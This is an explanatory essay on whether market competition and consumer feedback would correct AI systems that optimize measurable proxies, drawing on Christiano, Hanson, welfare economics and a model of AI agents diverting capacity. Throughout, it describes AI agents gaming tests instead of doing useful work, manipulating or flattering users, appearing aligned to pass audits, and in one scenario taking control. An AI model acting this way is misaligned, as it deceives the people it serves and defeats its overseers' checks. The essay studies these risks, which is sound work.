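# Whether Market Competition and Consumer Feedback Would Correct AI That Optimizes the Wrong Thing

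## The objection that markets would correct bad AI

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm to serve people well because it would otherwise lose customers, investors or revenue. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), many people cite it in response to the worry that companies will build AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, producing results that look good while slowly getting worse. They argue that such a system would be a bad product, and that the company selling it would lose business to companies with better ones.

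A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they actually want. Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline wants callers' problems solved but cannot listen to every call, so she pays her staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. This works for a while, since good staff do get through more calls. Then some of them discover that the quickest way to finish a call is to hang up. This is a proxy failure, which means that raising the proxy no longer serves the original goal, or actively harms it. The market objection handles this case well, because callers know when someone has hung up on them. They complain or take their business elsewhere, and the manager changes the bonus. Now suppose that she pays by callers' ratings instead, and the staff learn to give friendly, confident and wrong answers about pensions. The callers give five-star ratings and may not learn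 of the mistake for twenty years, if ever.

### The scenario

The best-known version of the worry comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, points out that trial and error works only when results can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, but can't use this method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement settles the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it lets people search enormous numbers of strategies for whichever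 scores best.

At first the proxies serve reasonably well, and later they come apart from what they stood for. Companies' profits, which once tracked value to consumers, come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who try to do some good with their money have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces drive down complaints and create a false sense of security. There may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. (Christiano also describes a sudden version, in which AI systems that seek influence end up taking control. The market objection is mainly a reply to the slow one.)

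Neither Christiano nor his critics expect companies to keep selling AI that fails visibly. In the comments under the post, he wrote that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. But he argued that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Even so, his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

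### How its holders put the objection

In its simplest form, the objection is that companies usually cater to what their customers want, and when they don't, companies that do will outcompete them. Law and regulation constrain them further. These forces already shape commercial AI products, as they shaped GPT-4, and there is no strong reason to expect them to stop when the products become more capable. Consumers, markets and regulators are therefore a better guide to the values of future AI than the private morals of a few developers.

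This argument has two qualifications that people tend to drop when they repeat it. First, training and running AI is cheaper per unit at very large scale, which may leave too few firms for competition to unseat a leading one, and a government might take over the industry. Second, and more damaging to its use here, the argument assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what its makers intend. It is about whose wishes an obedient AI would serve, so it cannot show that customers would force companies to make AI obedient.

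The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do make that further claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that market forces will do most to keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". In their example, a robot's owner tells it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and the maker would redesign it. Organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have already behaved well in less important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would never be given important decisions.

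Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and led the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and how much these would hurt the company was still unclear when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They think that safety helped cause commercial success here, and they may well be right, but four companies are a small sample, and regulation also played a part. A public authority took away Cruise's licence, and they describe the threat of revocation as a constant check on the companies.

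They also acknowledge where the argument fails. Social media feeds run on a kind of AI too, and they write that market forces there were arguably insufficient to align revenue with social benefit. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. A car crash is obvious, and so usually is the product involved, while research on the harms of social media remains contested. Cars have also had a century to acquire safety standards, and in the early decades few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job. They conclude that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. They add that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common in industrial history and that regulation should fill the gaps markets leave. They also note that a firm might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation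 for the damage it had already done.

A narrower argument is that a model has to be safe before anyone can sell it. No company could deploy a model throughout the economy if it could not reliably stop the model from breaking the law, and no board would approve a release while newspapers were reporting that serious experts expected a disaster. On this view, the ability to control a model becomes the main limit on making money from it, which gives companies a good reason to invest in safety. But much of the pressure comes from governments, the press and frightened voters rather than from customers. The argument's proponents have also offered it as advice to companies they thought were investing too little, and if those companies needed the advice, the incentive was not yet working.

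The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano directly in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In economics, an agent is someone paid to assist a principal. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can extract some extra income, and the principal gets less of what they wanted. Hanson accepts that this will happen with AI, but he expects the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value people get from their agents. If the share lost stays constant, people keep more as AI produces more. Christiano's scenario requires that share to rise so fast that people end up worse off than before, and Hanson knows of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. Losses in economists' models are modest even though the models typically assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch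 choosing advisers does worse, on average, when the available advisers are cleverer.

Hanson allows that the relation between humans and AI could be special, but puts the burden of argument on those who think so. They could start with his own list of what makes agency problems worse. These problems grow when neither the principal nor other agents can see what an agent is doing, when results are noisy, when the agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. In this literature, intelligence is harmless "all else equal", but greater AI capability might change several of these other conditions at once. The principals in the standard models are also usually as rational as the agents. The example of the young monarch is meant to answer that point, but a child monarch's protection comes largely from other adults being able to watch the regent.

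### Six premises

These arguments differ in emphasis, but a full argument that markets would correct AI that optimizes the wrong thing needs all of the following:

1. Customers can tell, in time to act on it, that the AI is serving them badly.
2. What customers choose reflects what is good for them.
3. The people who use the AI are the people who pay for it.
4. Dissatisfied customers can leave.
5. The harm falls on the customers and not on other people.
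6. Owners and managers respond to lost business, or the prospect of it, by fixing the fault.

If customers cannot tell that something is wrong with a product, market correction never begins, because nobody complains or leaves. A rival with a better product also has trouble proving it and charging for it, unless it can rely on a reputation for quality. The usual cause is information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other. This happens even with familiar technology. *Vehicle Safety*, a study of why the free market had not promoted safer car designs, blamed much of the public's apparent indifference to safety on a lack of information about how safe cars were. With advanced AI, the seller may not recognize the problem either. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which very few humans understand the most important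 domains.

The objection has a bigger problem if customers see what they are getting, like it, and are harmed by it anyway. Customers who don't notice a flaw only fail to correct it, but if they like the flaw, competition encourages it, because a firm that held back would lose sales to one that did not. Flattery is a likely example, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

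When a product's users are not the ones paying for it, a firm can lose their goodwill and keep its income. If a bank puts a chatbot on its helpline, the bank is the deployer, a firm that uses an AI model in its own product or operations. It pays the provider, the firm that built the model. The provider has good reason to please the bank, but callers' frustration matters to the provider only if it first hurts the bank. This may still happen, though the feedback is less direct.

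Even if customers know exactly how bad a service is, they cannot threaten the provider with lost revenue if they cannot leave. They can still put some pressure on it by complaining, suing or lobbying. Christiano described an extreme case in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have built a collective system of AI far more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, and the system could stop them from undoing the change.

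An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. Where the harm from AI takes this form, better information for customers would not help, because they have nothing to complain about. In the regulatory capture that Christiano's scenario describes, for example, a company that buys an AI system to win over its regulators, and gets favourable rules, has a product that did what it wanted.

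The argument depends least on its last premise. If managers refuse to change, customers and capital can move to a competitor, and the market corrects the fault by replacing the firm. This doesn't work if the competitors have the same fault. That is a real possibility when they all train their models in similar ways, or when nobody yet knows how to fix the fault.

Whether the premises hold depends on the fault as much as on the product. Customers notice at once when a chatbot crashes, but not when the same chatbot gives subtly bad medical advice. Where a premise is false and the market doesn't correct a fault, courts, journalists, professional standards and engineers who care about their work still can. A false premise is therefore not in itself evidence that Christiano's scenario will happen.

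### An early reply

Christiano answered the objection in an exchange about a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competition works throughout the story, and it drives firms to hand their management over to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another and sell people large quantities of very cheap goods. Eventually even their own boards cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", and the cheap goods make it nearly impossible to show a court any harm to consumers.

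Critch thought that companies worth trillions of dollars would keep trying to make their AI do what they wanted, and that additional researchers should work on cooperation between systems instead. Christiano agreed that large investment would probably come, but worried that it would come late. He also thought that for many uses, people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems, which do not really pursue what their users want, as long as the systems appeared to do a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits humans could follow. Commercial incentives might therefore not make systems aligned enough to be safe. This argument challenges the first premise without assuming foolish customers or negligent managers, but it does require a fault that the best available inspection would miss. Christiano was also describing future systems, so he identified a way the market could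 fail but did not show that it will.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an earlier answer in the discussion of Christiano's 2019 post. He argued that a long middle period of hidden decline would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things such as click-maximizing feeds. If they had already lost the ability to reverse it, the outcome would be much worse than the slow decline Christiano described. On Shulman's view, customers can get help from AI in judging AI, as long as some of the AI available to them is already honest.

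## What economics proves about competitive markets

The strongest general result in favour of competitive markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently proved in its modern form in 1951. The theorem gives conditions under which competition leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning one where no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Markets for AI services meet some of these conditions and break others. The market objection also depends on several claims that the theorem would not establish even if all the conditions held.

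### The theorem and its proof

The model economy has any number of consumers, firms and goods, and one price for each good. Every consumer buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Every firm picks the production plan that earns the most profit at the going prices. Consumers own the firms and everything else, so all income ends up with them. If the amounts people want to buy match the amounts on offer, the economy is in competitive equilibrium.

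Economists have proved that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if consumers' preferences are locally non-satiated, meaning that for any bundle a consumer has, there is a slightly different one they would prefer.

The proof is short. Suppose that another feasible allocation would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Ben likes his new bundle at least as much as his old one, and it must cost at least his whole income. If it cost less, he would have money to spare, and by non-satiation he could afford a slightly different bundle that he liked even better. But then the bundle he originally chose was not the best he could afford, which contradicts the definition of equilibrium. The same goes for everyone else, so the new bundles together cost more than everyone's income together. Write p for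 the prices, x′ for the new bundles, e for what people own at the start and y for what the firms produce, net of what they use up. Then

p · Σx′ > p · e + p · Σy

Firms were already maximizing profit, so any other production plan y′ is worth no more than y at these prices. The new bundles therefore cost more than p · e + p · Σy′, the value of everything available under the new plan. But the new bundles consist of those same goods, so they cannot cost more than that. This is a contradiction, so no such allocation exists.

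This result follows almost directly from the assumptions behind the set-up. *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes efficiency as a minimal requirement that the economy waste no resources. The slides add that if a market is inefficient in a way that an intervention could fix, it must violate one of the theorem's assumptions. The assumptions can therefore serve as a checklist for AI markets.

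### The conditions in markets for AI

The theorem requires every buyer and seller to be a price-taker, meaning too small to affect prices. A person with a chatbot subscription is a price-taker, but the providers of the most capable models are few and set their own prices. Companies that rent out computers to run freely downloadable models come closer to being price-takers, because their customers can get the same model elsewhere. The usual harm from market power is that some people go without a service even though they would have paid more than it costs to provide. This is a real loss but not a proxy failure. Market power matters to the objection mainly because it leaves dissatisfied customers with fewer alternatives.

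There must also be a market for everything people care about, including things delivered later or only in certain circumstances. In Arrow and Debreu's economy, Ann can pay today for an umbrella that she will receive next March if it rains. In reality, she cannot buy a promise that her AI assistant will still give her honest advice in ten years, after the company has changed hands. The handbook chapter *Incomplete Markets* (1991) mentions this limited ability to make commitments about the future and, in the broadest sense, also counts externalities and public goods as missing markets. If one firm's AI damages software that other firms rely on, no price compensates them. The proof rules out such effects by assuming that Ann's well-being depends only on her own bundle of goods.

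The proof also assumes that Ann knows what her bundle contains. Correct pension advice and plausible but wrong pension advice are different goods, and they would sell at different prices if buyers could tell them apart. Buyers can more or less judge the quality of some AI services, as when a programmer sees whether code runs. But much advice is a credence good, which means buyers often cannot judge its quality even after using it. A single chatbot can provide both kinds of service, since people ask it to draft birthday messages and to explain blood tests.

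Non-satiation causes no difficulty. People need not always want more AI, so long as they could always use a little more of something.

Even if all of these conditions held, the theorem would apply only to an economy already in equilibrium. It does not show that an economy gets there, or how long that would take. The proof does not include customers who complain, firms that learn from their mistakes or rivals that enter with something better. The market objection is a claim about that process, so anyone who expects customers to drive out bad AI needs a separate argument that they will do so before much harm occurs.

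Efficiency is also different from fairness. If one person owned everything, the outcome would be efficient, because any transfer to the others would cost the owner something. (Under a second welfare theorem, which has stricter conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome it likes by redistributing wealth first and letting people trade afterwards. In practice governments lack the information to redistribute without also changing people's incentives.)

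More importantly for AI, the theorem takes people's preferences as given and measures how well off they are by those preferences. If customers prefer a chatbot that flatters them to one that corrects them, a market full of flattering chatbots can be Pareto efficient. The theorem therefore doesn't support the objection's second premise, that what customers choose reflects what is good for them.

### When buyers lack information

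No real market meets the conditions exactly, and Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, gave a reason to doubt that coming close is enough. They studied competitive economies in which some markets are missing or some people lack information, which they took to include all economies "for practical purposes". A government that knew everything could improve on such a market, so they used a fairer test, called constrained Pareto efficiency. An economy passes if a government with no better information than the people in it could not help some of them without hurting others. They found that these economies generically fail the test, which means they pass only when separate effects happen to cancel exactly.

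A small price change usually does no net harm. If the price of bread rises slightly, sellers gain what buyers lose. People also adjust how much they buy and make, but because they had already chosen what was best for them, small adjustments leave them almost no worse off. Greenwald and Stiglitz added variables, called z, that affect households or firms, such as the level of pollution and the average quality of the goods on sale. Each household or firm takes z as given, although the market as a whole may determine it.

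Now let the government introduce a small tax t and pay each household just enough to leave it as well off as before. If the government has money left over, it can make people better off. Starting from no taxes at all, the change in what it has left is

dR/dt = Π − B

where Π is the extra profit that firms make because z has changed, and B is the extra income that households need because z has changed. If the tax improves average quality, households need less income to be equally well off, so B is negative and the government has a surplus. If the tax makes quality worse, a subsidy will produce the surplus instead. There is nothing to gain only if z does not respond to taxes or the two terms cancel.

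In one of the paper's applications, which resembles a market for AI services, sellers know the quality of what they sell, but buyers know only the market's average quality. A company with an unusually reliable assistant therefore gets the same price as everyone else, so it has less reason to offer one. In this case, any small tax that raises average quality does good. The government doesn't have to count the cost of supplying better products separately, because sellers have already weighed that cost in deciding what to sell.

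The method also shows how large a corrective tax should be. Suppose that a tax on alcohol reduces car accidents, and that drivers take too little care because they are partly insured. A small tax is then always worthwhile. But as the tax rises, people give up drinks that they valued at more than the cost of making them. The government should raise the tax only until a further increase would add as much to this loss as to the benefit from fewer accidents.

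Defenders of markets can fairly reply that the result shows a helpful tax exists, but the help might be tiny. Greenwald and Stiglitz also ignored politics, and they acknowledged in a footnote that critics might therefore deny they had shown that a real improvement was possible. An AI regulator would have to find the right tax, get it past legislators whom AI companies lobby, and measure qualities that expert users struggle to judge. An imperfect market may still be better than the available alternatives. Neither theorem settles that comparison, which depends on the particular market and government.

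People can also try to repair the market. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) recommends insurance, auditing, procurement rules and due diligence as incentives for responsible AI development, alongside regulation. In the theorem's terms, these supply some of the missing markets and information. An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen. Insurance should work best for mistakes that lead to claims. An insurer will learn much less about the faults Christiano described, which nobody notices or traces to the AI.

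### Adding an AI that pursues a proxy

Neither theorem includes anything like an AI system with the wrong goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that problem. A person cares about several things but gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them. In one example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the robot eventually improves the proxy at the expense of diversity and well-being. The designers benefit at first, but later lose more than they gained. The paper proves that under certain conditions the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided the neglected things can get bad enough. The person can do better by revising the proxy along the way, which is roughly what the market objection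 expects companies to do.

That model has no prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) puts a similar AI agent into a model of a whole economy. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

The model economy has many small, identical firms, each with a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. Each firm's AI agent uses part of it, a, for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task that earns a proxy score. For example, a coding agent may use its computing power to pass performance tests instead of writing software that works. The owner then hires workers, and the firm's output depends on both the workers and a. A common loss, such as a breakdown of systems that many firms share, may destroy part of every firm's output. This loss becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more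 capacity.

Each agent chooses b to maximize

m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit before any common loss, and m is the share of it that the firm can expect to keep once the chance of a loss is taken into account. The proxy score is f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight on the proxy and b₀ governs how quickly the rewards of diversion tail off. If the agent diverts anything, its best choice satisfies the first-order condition

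m × Π′ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the proxy score the agent gains.

Much depends on the agent's objective including profit, because anything that makes useful work more profitable then gives the agent a reason to do more of it. If the objective included only the proxy, the agent would divert all its capacity to the proxy, whatever the prices. The owner also knows the agent's objective and correctly predicts what it will do, though in the basic model the owner can neither change the objective nor enforce how the agent uses its capacity. Nobody in the model mistakes the proxy score for real output, whereas in Christiano's scenario investors' advisers deceive them about what their money has achieved. These assumptions make it easier for markets to correct the agent, but the model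 also makes correction harder by not letting firms switch to a better-behaved AI from a rival provider. Pinter leaves switching for future research.

### How prices restrain the agent

In a simple case from Pinter's appendix, A and b₀ both equal 1 and, with no diversion, one more unit of useful AI work adds 0.10 to profit. Suppose ψ is 0.147, and ignore the common loss for now. The first unit of diversion is worth 0.147 to the agent in proxy score and costs it only 0.10 in profit, so the agent begins to divert. If useful work stayed worth 0.10, the agent would stop diverting at 47% of capacity.

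But useful work becomes more valuable as less of it gets done, which would reduce diversion to 22% even if wages stayed the same. Wages also fall, because firms with less useful AI want fewer workers, and cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. This reduces diversion further, to 20%, where the profit lost and the proxy score gained are both about 0.122 per unit.

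With these numbers, most of the restraint comes from diminishing returns inside each firm, and the change in wages contributes only about two percentage points. The wage change leads agents to divert less because labour has become cheaper, not because customers complain or leave, as the market objection describes. Wages, output and total profits are all lower than they would be if no agent diverted anything.

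Suppose that the common loss would destroy half of all output, and that its probability is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the share of capacity that agents divert across the economy. The loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a breakdown next month eliminates the income from the software. The risk lowers m, so each agent gives less weight to useful work and diverts more capacity, which raises the risk further. Diversion rises from 20% to 26%, and the probability of the loss reaches 23%. If the loss reduced the proxy score and profits in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still put everyone's income at risk.

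With a more severe loss, the same economy can have several equilibria. Pinter gives an example in which the common loss destroys 99% of output, and agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, even though the firms, technology and agents' objectives are identical. When agents expect little diversion elsewhere, they expect firms to keep most of their profits, which makes useful work worth doing. If they expect a lot of diversion, they see little reward for useful work and favor the proxy. People are best off at 3% and worst off at 87%. The model does not include how the economy would move between equilibria, so it cannot show that market forces would lead to the 3% outcome.

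The weight on the proxy, ψ, also matters, and raising it can change the outcome abruptly. In the same example, an economy with no diversion is an equilibrium as long as ψ is no more than 0.020, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. Once ψ passes about 0.027, only the equilibrium with very high diversion remains.

Each of these agents is too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms, as a large AI provider might. Diversion lowers the wage bills of the controller's clients, which makes it more attractive to the controller than to a small agent, but it also puts all those clients at risk, which makes it less attractive. Concentrating control could therefore increase or reduce diversion.

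### Whether firms would install too much AI

In a further version of the model, owners decide how much AI capacity to install. Each owner accounts for how the firm's own agent will behave but treats wages and the common risk as fixed, and so ignores three effects of everyone installing more. First, firms bid up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion. Second, the greater risk of a common loss encourages still more diversion, because firms expect to keep less of their profits. Third, the common loss becomes more likely. In a one-sector economy where the feedback from risk is not too strong, all three effects make private investment excessive. Pinter gives an example in which firms install 1 unit of capacity each when 0.86 would be best for people overall. At the level firms choose, additional capacity costs 0.200 per unit and brings a social benefit of 0.141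 on the same scale.

The wage effect is an example of what Greenwald and Stiglitz described. A higher wage moves income from owners to workers. Ordinarily the gain and the loss would cancel, but here the higher wage also changes how agents use their capacity, and owners cannot enforce how it is used. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, all three effects would vanish and firms would install the right amount. The wage effect also vanishes if owners commit to hiring before the agents decide how to use their capacity, but the two effects of common risk remain.

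With two sectors, more AI can make people better off. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and people want both. Software agents divert about 61% of their capacity from useful work, while device agents divert only 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, and software agents return some of their capacity to useful work. This outweighs the small extra diversion in the device sector, so total diversion falls and people are better off. More AI in the software sector makes people worse off.

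A tax on AI capacity can therefore help or hurt, depending on which sector it falls on. In the same example, a small tax raises welfare if it falls on software capacity or equally on software and device capacity, but lowers welfare if it falls on device capacity alone. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights on the proxy. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. The result also depends on people needing both goods. If they can easily substitute one for the other, expanding one sector no longer reduces total diversion.

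Owners might instead pay to check what their agents are doing, for instance with hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for code that only appears to work. In the model, they may check too much. When every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. If firms face no common risk, people would be slightly better off if firms checked a little less. A common risk means that checking also protects other firms, so firms may check either too much or too little. Pinter finds that, under fairly general conditions, it helps if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output does not fall, and the common loss becomes less likely.

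Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how much any of this matters. As a first attempt at estimating them, Pinter asked four AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) to assess an imaginary British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. Each gave three sets of estimates of how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive that loss. With their central estimates, the economic model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases, with agents diverting between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

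This is weak evidence that diversion is low. The AI models had supplied low figures for diversion, so the calculation was bound to return something similar, and their answers differed on what counted as diversion. The calculation is more informative about the feedback, which is small if the estimates are roughly right. But the AI models also described 36 other scenarios, and the chance of a common loss was about 68% in one of these and 83% in another. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges in a single response, though no AI model had proposed that combination. Better estimates would require data on how much capacity real agents divert, and on how this changes with market prices and with the way firms reward the agents.

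## How competition can reward quality

The market objection relies less on price effects like those in Pinter's model than on a company's wish to keep its good name.

An experience good is a product whose quality the buyer learns only by using it. Restaurant meals are experience goods, and so is much of what AI companies sell. A programmer can't tell from a sales page whether a coding assistant writes reliable software, but will have a fair idea after using it for a week. The seller of an experience good could promise high quality, deliver something cheaper to make, and keep the savings until buyers notice. Economists have worked out when a seller would rather keep its promise, and many AI services seem to meet the condition.

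### A good name as something to lose

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court enforces promises and managers care only about money. But it also assumes that buyers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer soon loses everyone who wanted high quality.

The threat of losing customers doesn't keep firms honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it takes the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality, which they can check before they buy, so no firm makes the better product, even if people would gladly pay what it costs.

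A price above cost can give a firm a reason to maintain quality. The firm will do so if the present value of the future profit from its good reputation exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium buyers pay to "protection money".

New firms would normally undercut a firm that makes high profits, but here buyers distrust a firm that charges too little, because it would not have enough to lose. Firms therefore compete by spending on things such as signs, shop fittings and advertising, which lose their value if the firm loses its good name. This spending uses up the excess profit and serves as collateral. It could explain why companies pay celebrities to endorse products the celebrities know nothing about. The advertisement shows buyers that the firm has spent money it can recover only through years of sales.

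A large AI provider has a lot of this collateral. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers who feel cheated by one of a firm's products may stop buying the others, so each product helps to guarantee the rest. This applies to a company that sells a chatbot, a coding tool and a business service under one name. People also use AI assistants every day and compare them in public, which shortens the time a company can profit from cheating.

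But the mechanism works poorly when a cheating firm can greatly expand its sales at little extra cost, because the one-time gain is then very large. Klein and Leffler's extreme case is money, which costs almost nothing to print. An AI provider is closer to that case than a restaurant is, although each answer uses some computing power.

Competition can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where people can't judge quality perfectly even after using the product. High-quality firms still had more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others. If an AI assistant has millions of users, a slightly higher rate of disappointment could lose its provider many customers, even if most users never notice a fault. This works only if worse products disappoint people more often.

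### How long a fault can stay hidden

Reputation rewards a firm only after a delay. In Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, high-quality products sell for more than they cost to make, which discourages firms from cutting quality to profit before buyers notice. This premium also repays firms for the cost of building a reputation. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), shows how the profit needed to discourage quality cuts depends on the delay.

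Suppose that an honest firm earns a margin of m per customer each year. It could save s per customer each year by cutting quality, but after T years its customers would find out and leave for good. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of £1 next year. At 10% interest, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The firm gains s in each of the first T years, which is worth

s × (1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = s × (1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ)

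It loses m in every year after that, which is worth

m × (δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = m × δ^T / (1 − δ)

Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

m ≥ s × (δ^(−T) − 1)

For example, suppose a company could save £20 a year per customer by no longer checking its AI assistant's answers. At 10% interest, if customers would find out after one year that it had stopped, the company needs an annual margin of £2 per customer to have a financial reason to keep checking. It needs about £12 if they would take five years to find out, and about £115 if they would take twenty.

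Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller margin, because it has more future sales to lose. A firm that may not survive needs a larger one. The table gives the margin as a multiple of the annual saving from cheating, at 10% interest.

| Delay before customers find out | Steady sales | Sales grow 5% a year | 10% chance of closing each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
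| 5 years | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 5.7 | 1.5 | 54 |

Even a struggling company has good reason to be honest about faults that will come to light within a year. If a fault will take twenty years to appear, its incentive to be honest depends heavily on whether it expects to still exist by then. Few AI companies can be confident of that, and a manager who plans to leave in three years may care even less.

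These figures assume that the firm knows when customers will find out. Shapiro also considers buyers who have some chance of discovering the true quality in each period. If that chance is d per year and the interest rate is r, the firm needs a margin of only s × r/d. With a 5% chance each year, a fault stays hidden for twenty years on average, but the necessary margin is 2 times the saving instead of 5.7, because the firm could be caught as early as next year.

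This makes the case for market correction considerably stronger. Rivals, journalists and academic researchers test AI products all the time, so a provider can rarely count on a fault staying hidden for a fixed number of years. But random testing can't reveal a harm sooner if the harm takes decades to appear, as some of tobacco's harms did. And with credence goods, customers may never find out, in which case no margin is large enough to make providers maintain quality.

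Regulation can also make reputation work better. If the law sets a higher minimum quality, a firm saves less by cheating, so honest firms need a smaller margin and can charge less for good products. People who wanted the cheapest version lose out, but Shapiro finds that the best minimum standard still excludes some products that people would have bought. Inspectors must be able to measure whether products meet the standard.

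### Evidence from restaurants and chatbots

The best-known evidence that better information raises quality comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared restaurants' hygiene and revenue before and after the change, and compared hospital admissions with those in the rest of California. Inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not explain the drop in admissions.

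The finding about illness has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions there would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Customers may still have rewarded restaurants that had better grades, and the market objection depends on that. But a hygiene score is a proxy for preventing illness, and the evidence that scores rose is much better than the evidence that fewer people fell ill.

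Good behaviour has also been profitable in AI. Companies trained their chatbots on human feedback largely because this made the chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass the companies. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI trained the public version to avoid such answers. It didn't have to lose customers first, because it could foresee what would happen if it sold the earlier version. A tester could also find this fault in a single conversation, which puts it at the easy end of Shapiro's scale.

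### AI systems with different biases

Reputation can keep a good product from getting worse, and competition might also help when every available product is biased. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that someone who can choose among several AI systems with different biases may do nearly as well as they would with a single system whose goals exactly match theirs.

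In their example, a doctor consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are two companies with one drug each, and each model scores a treatment by the patient's health, plus a bonus b if the doctor prescribes the sponsor's drug. The average of the two scores is then health plus b/2 for either drug, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

The general condition is that the user's utility, a measure of how good each outcome is for her, lies approximately in the convex hull of the AIs' utilities. This means that some weighted average of theirs, plus a constant, comes close to hers. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of AI number i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

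|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The smaller ε is, the better the match. Nobody has to know the weights.

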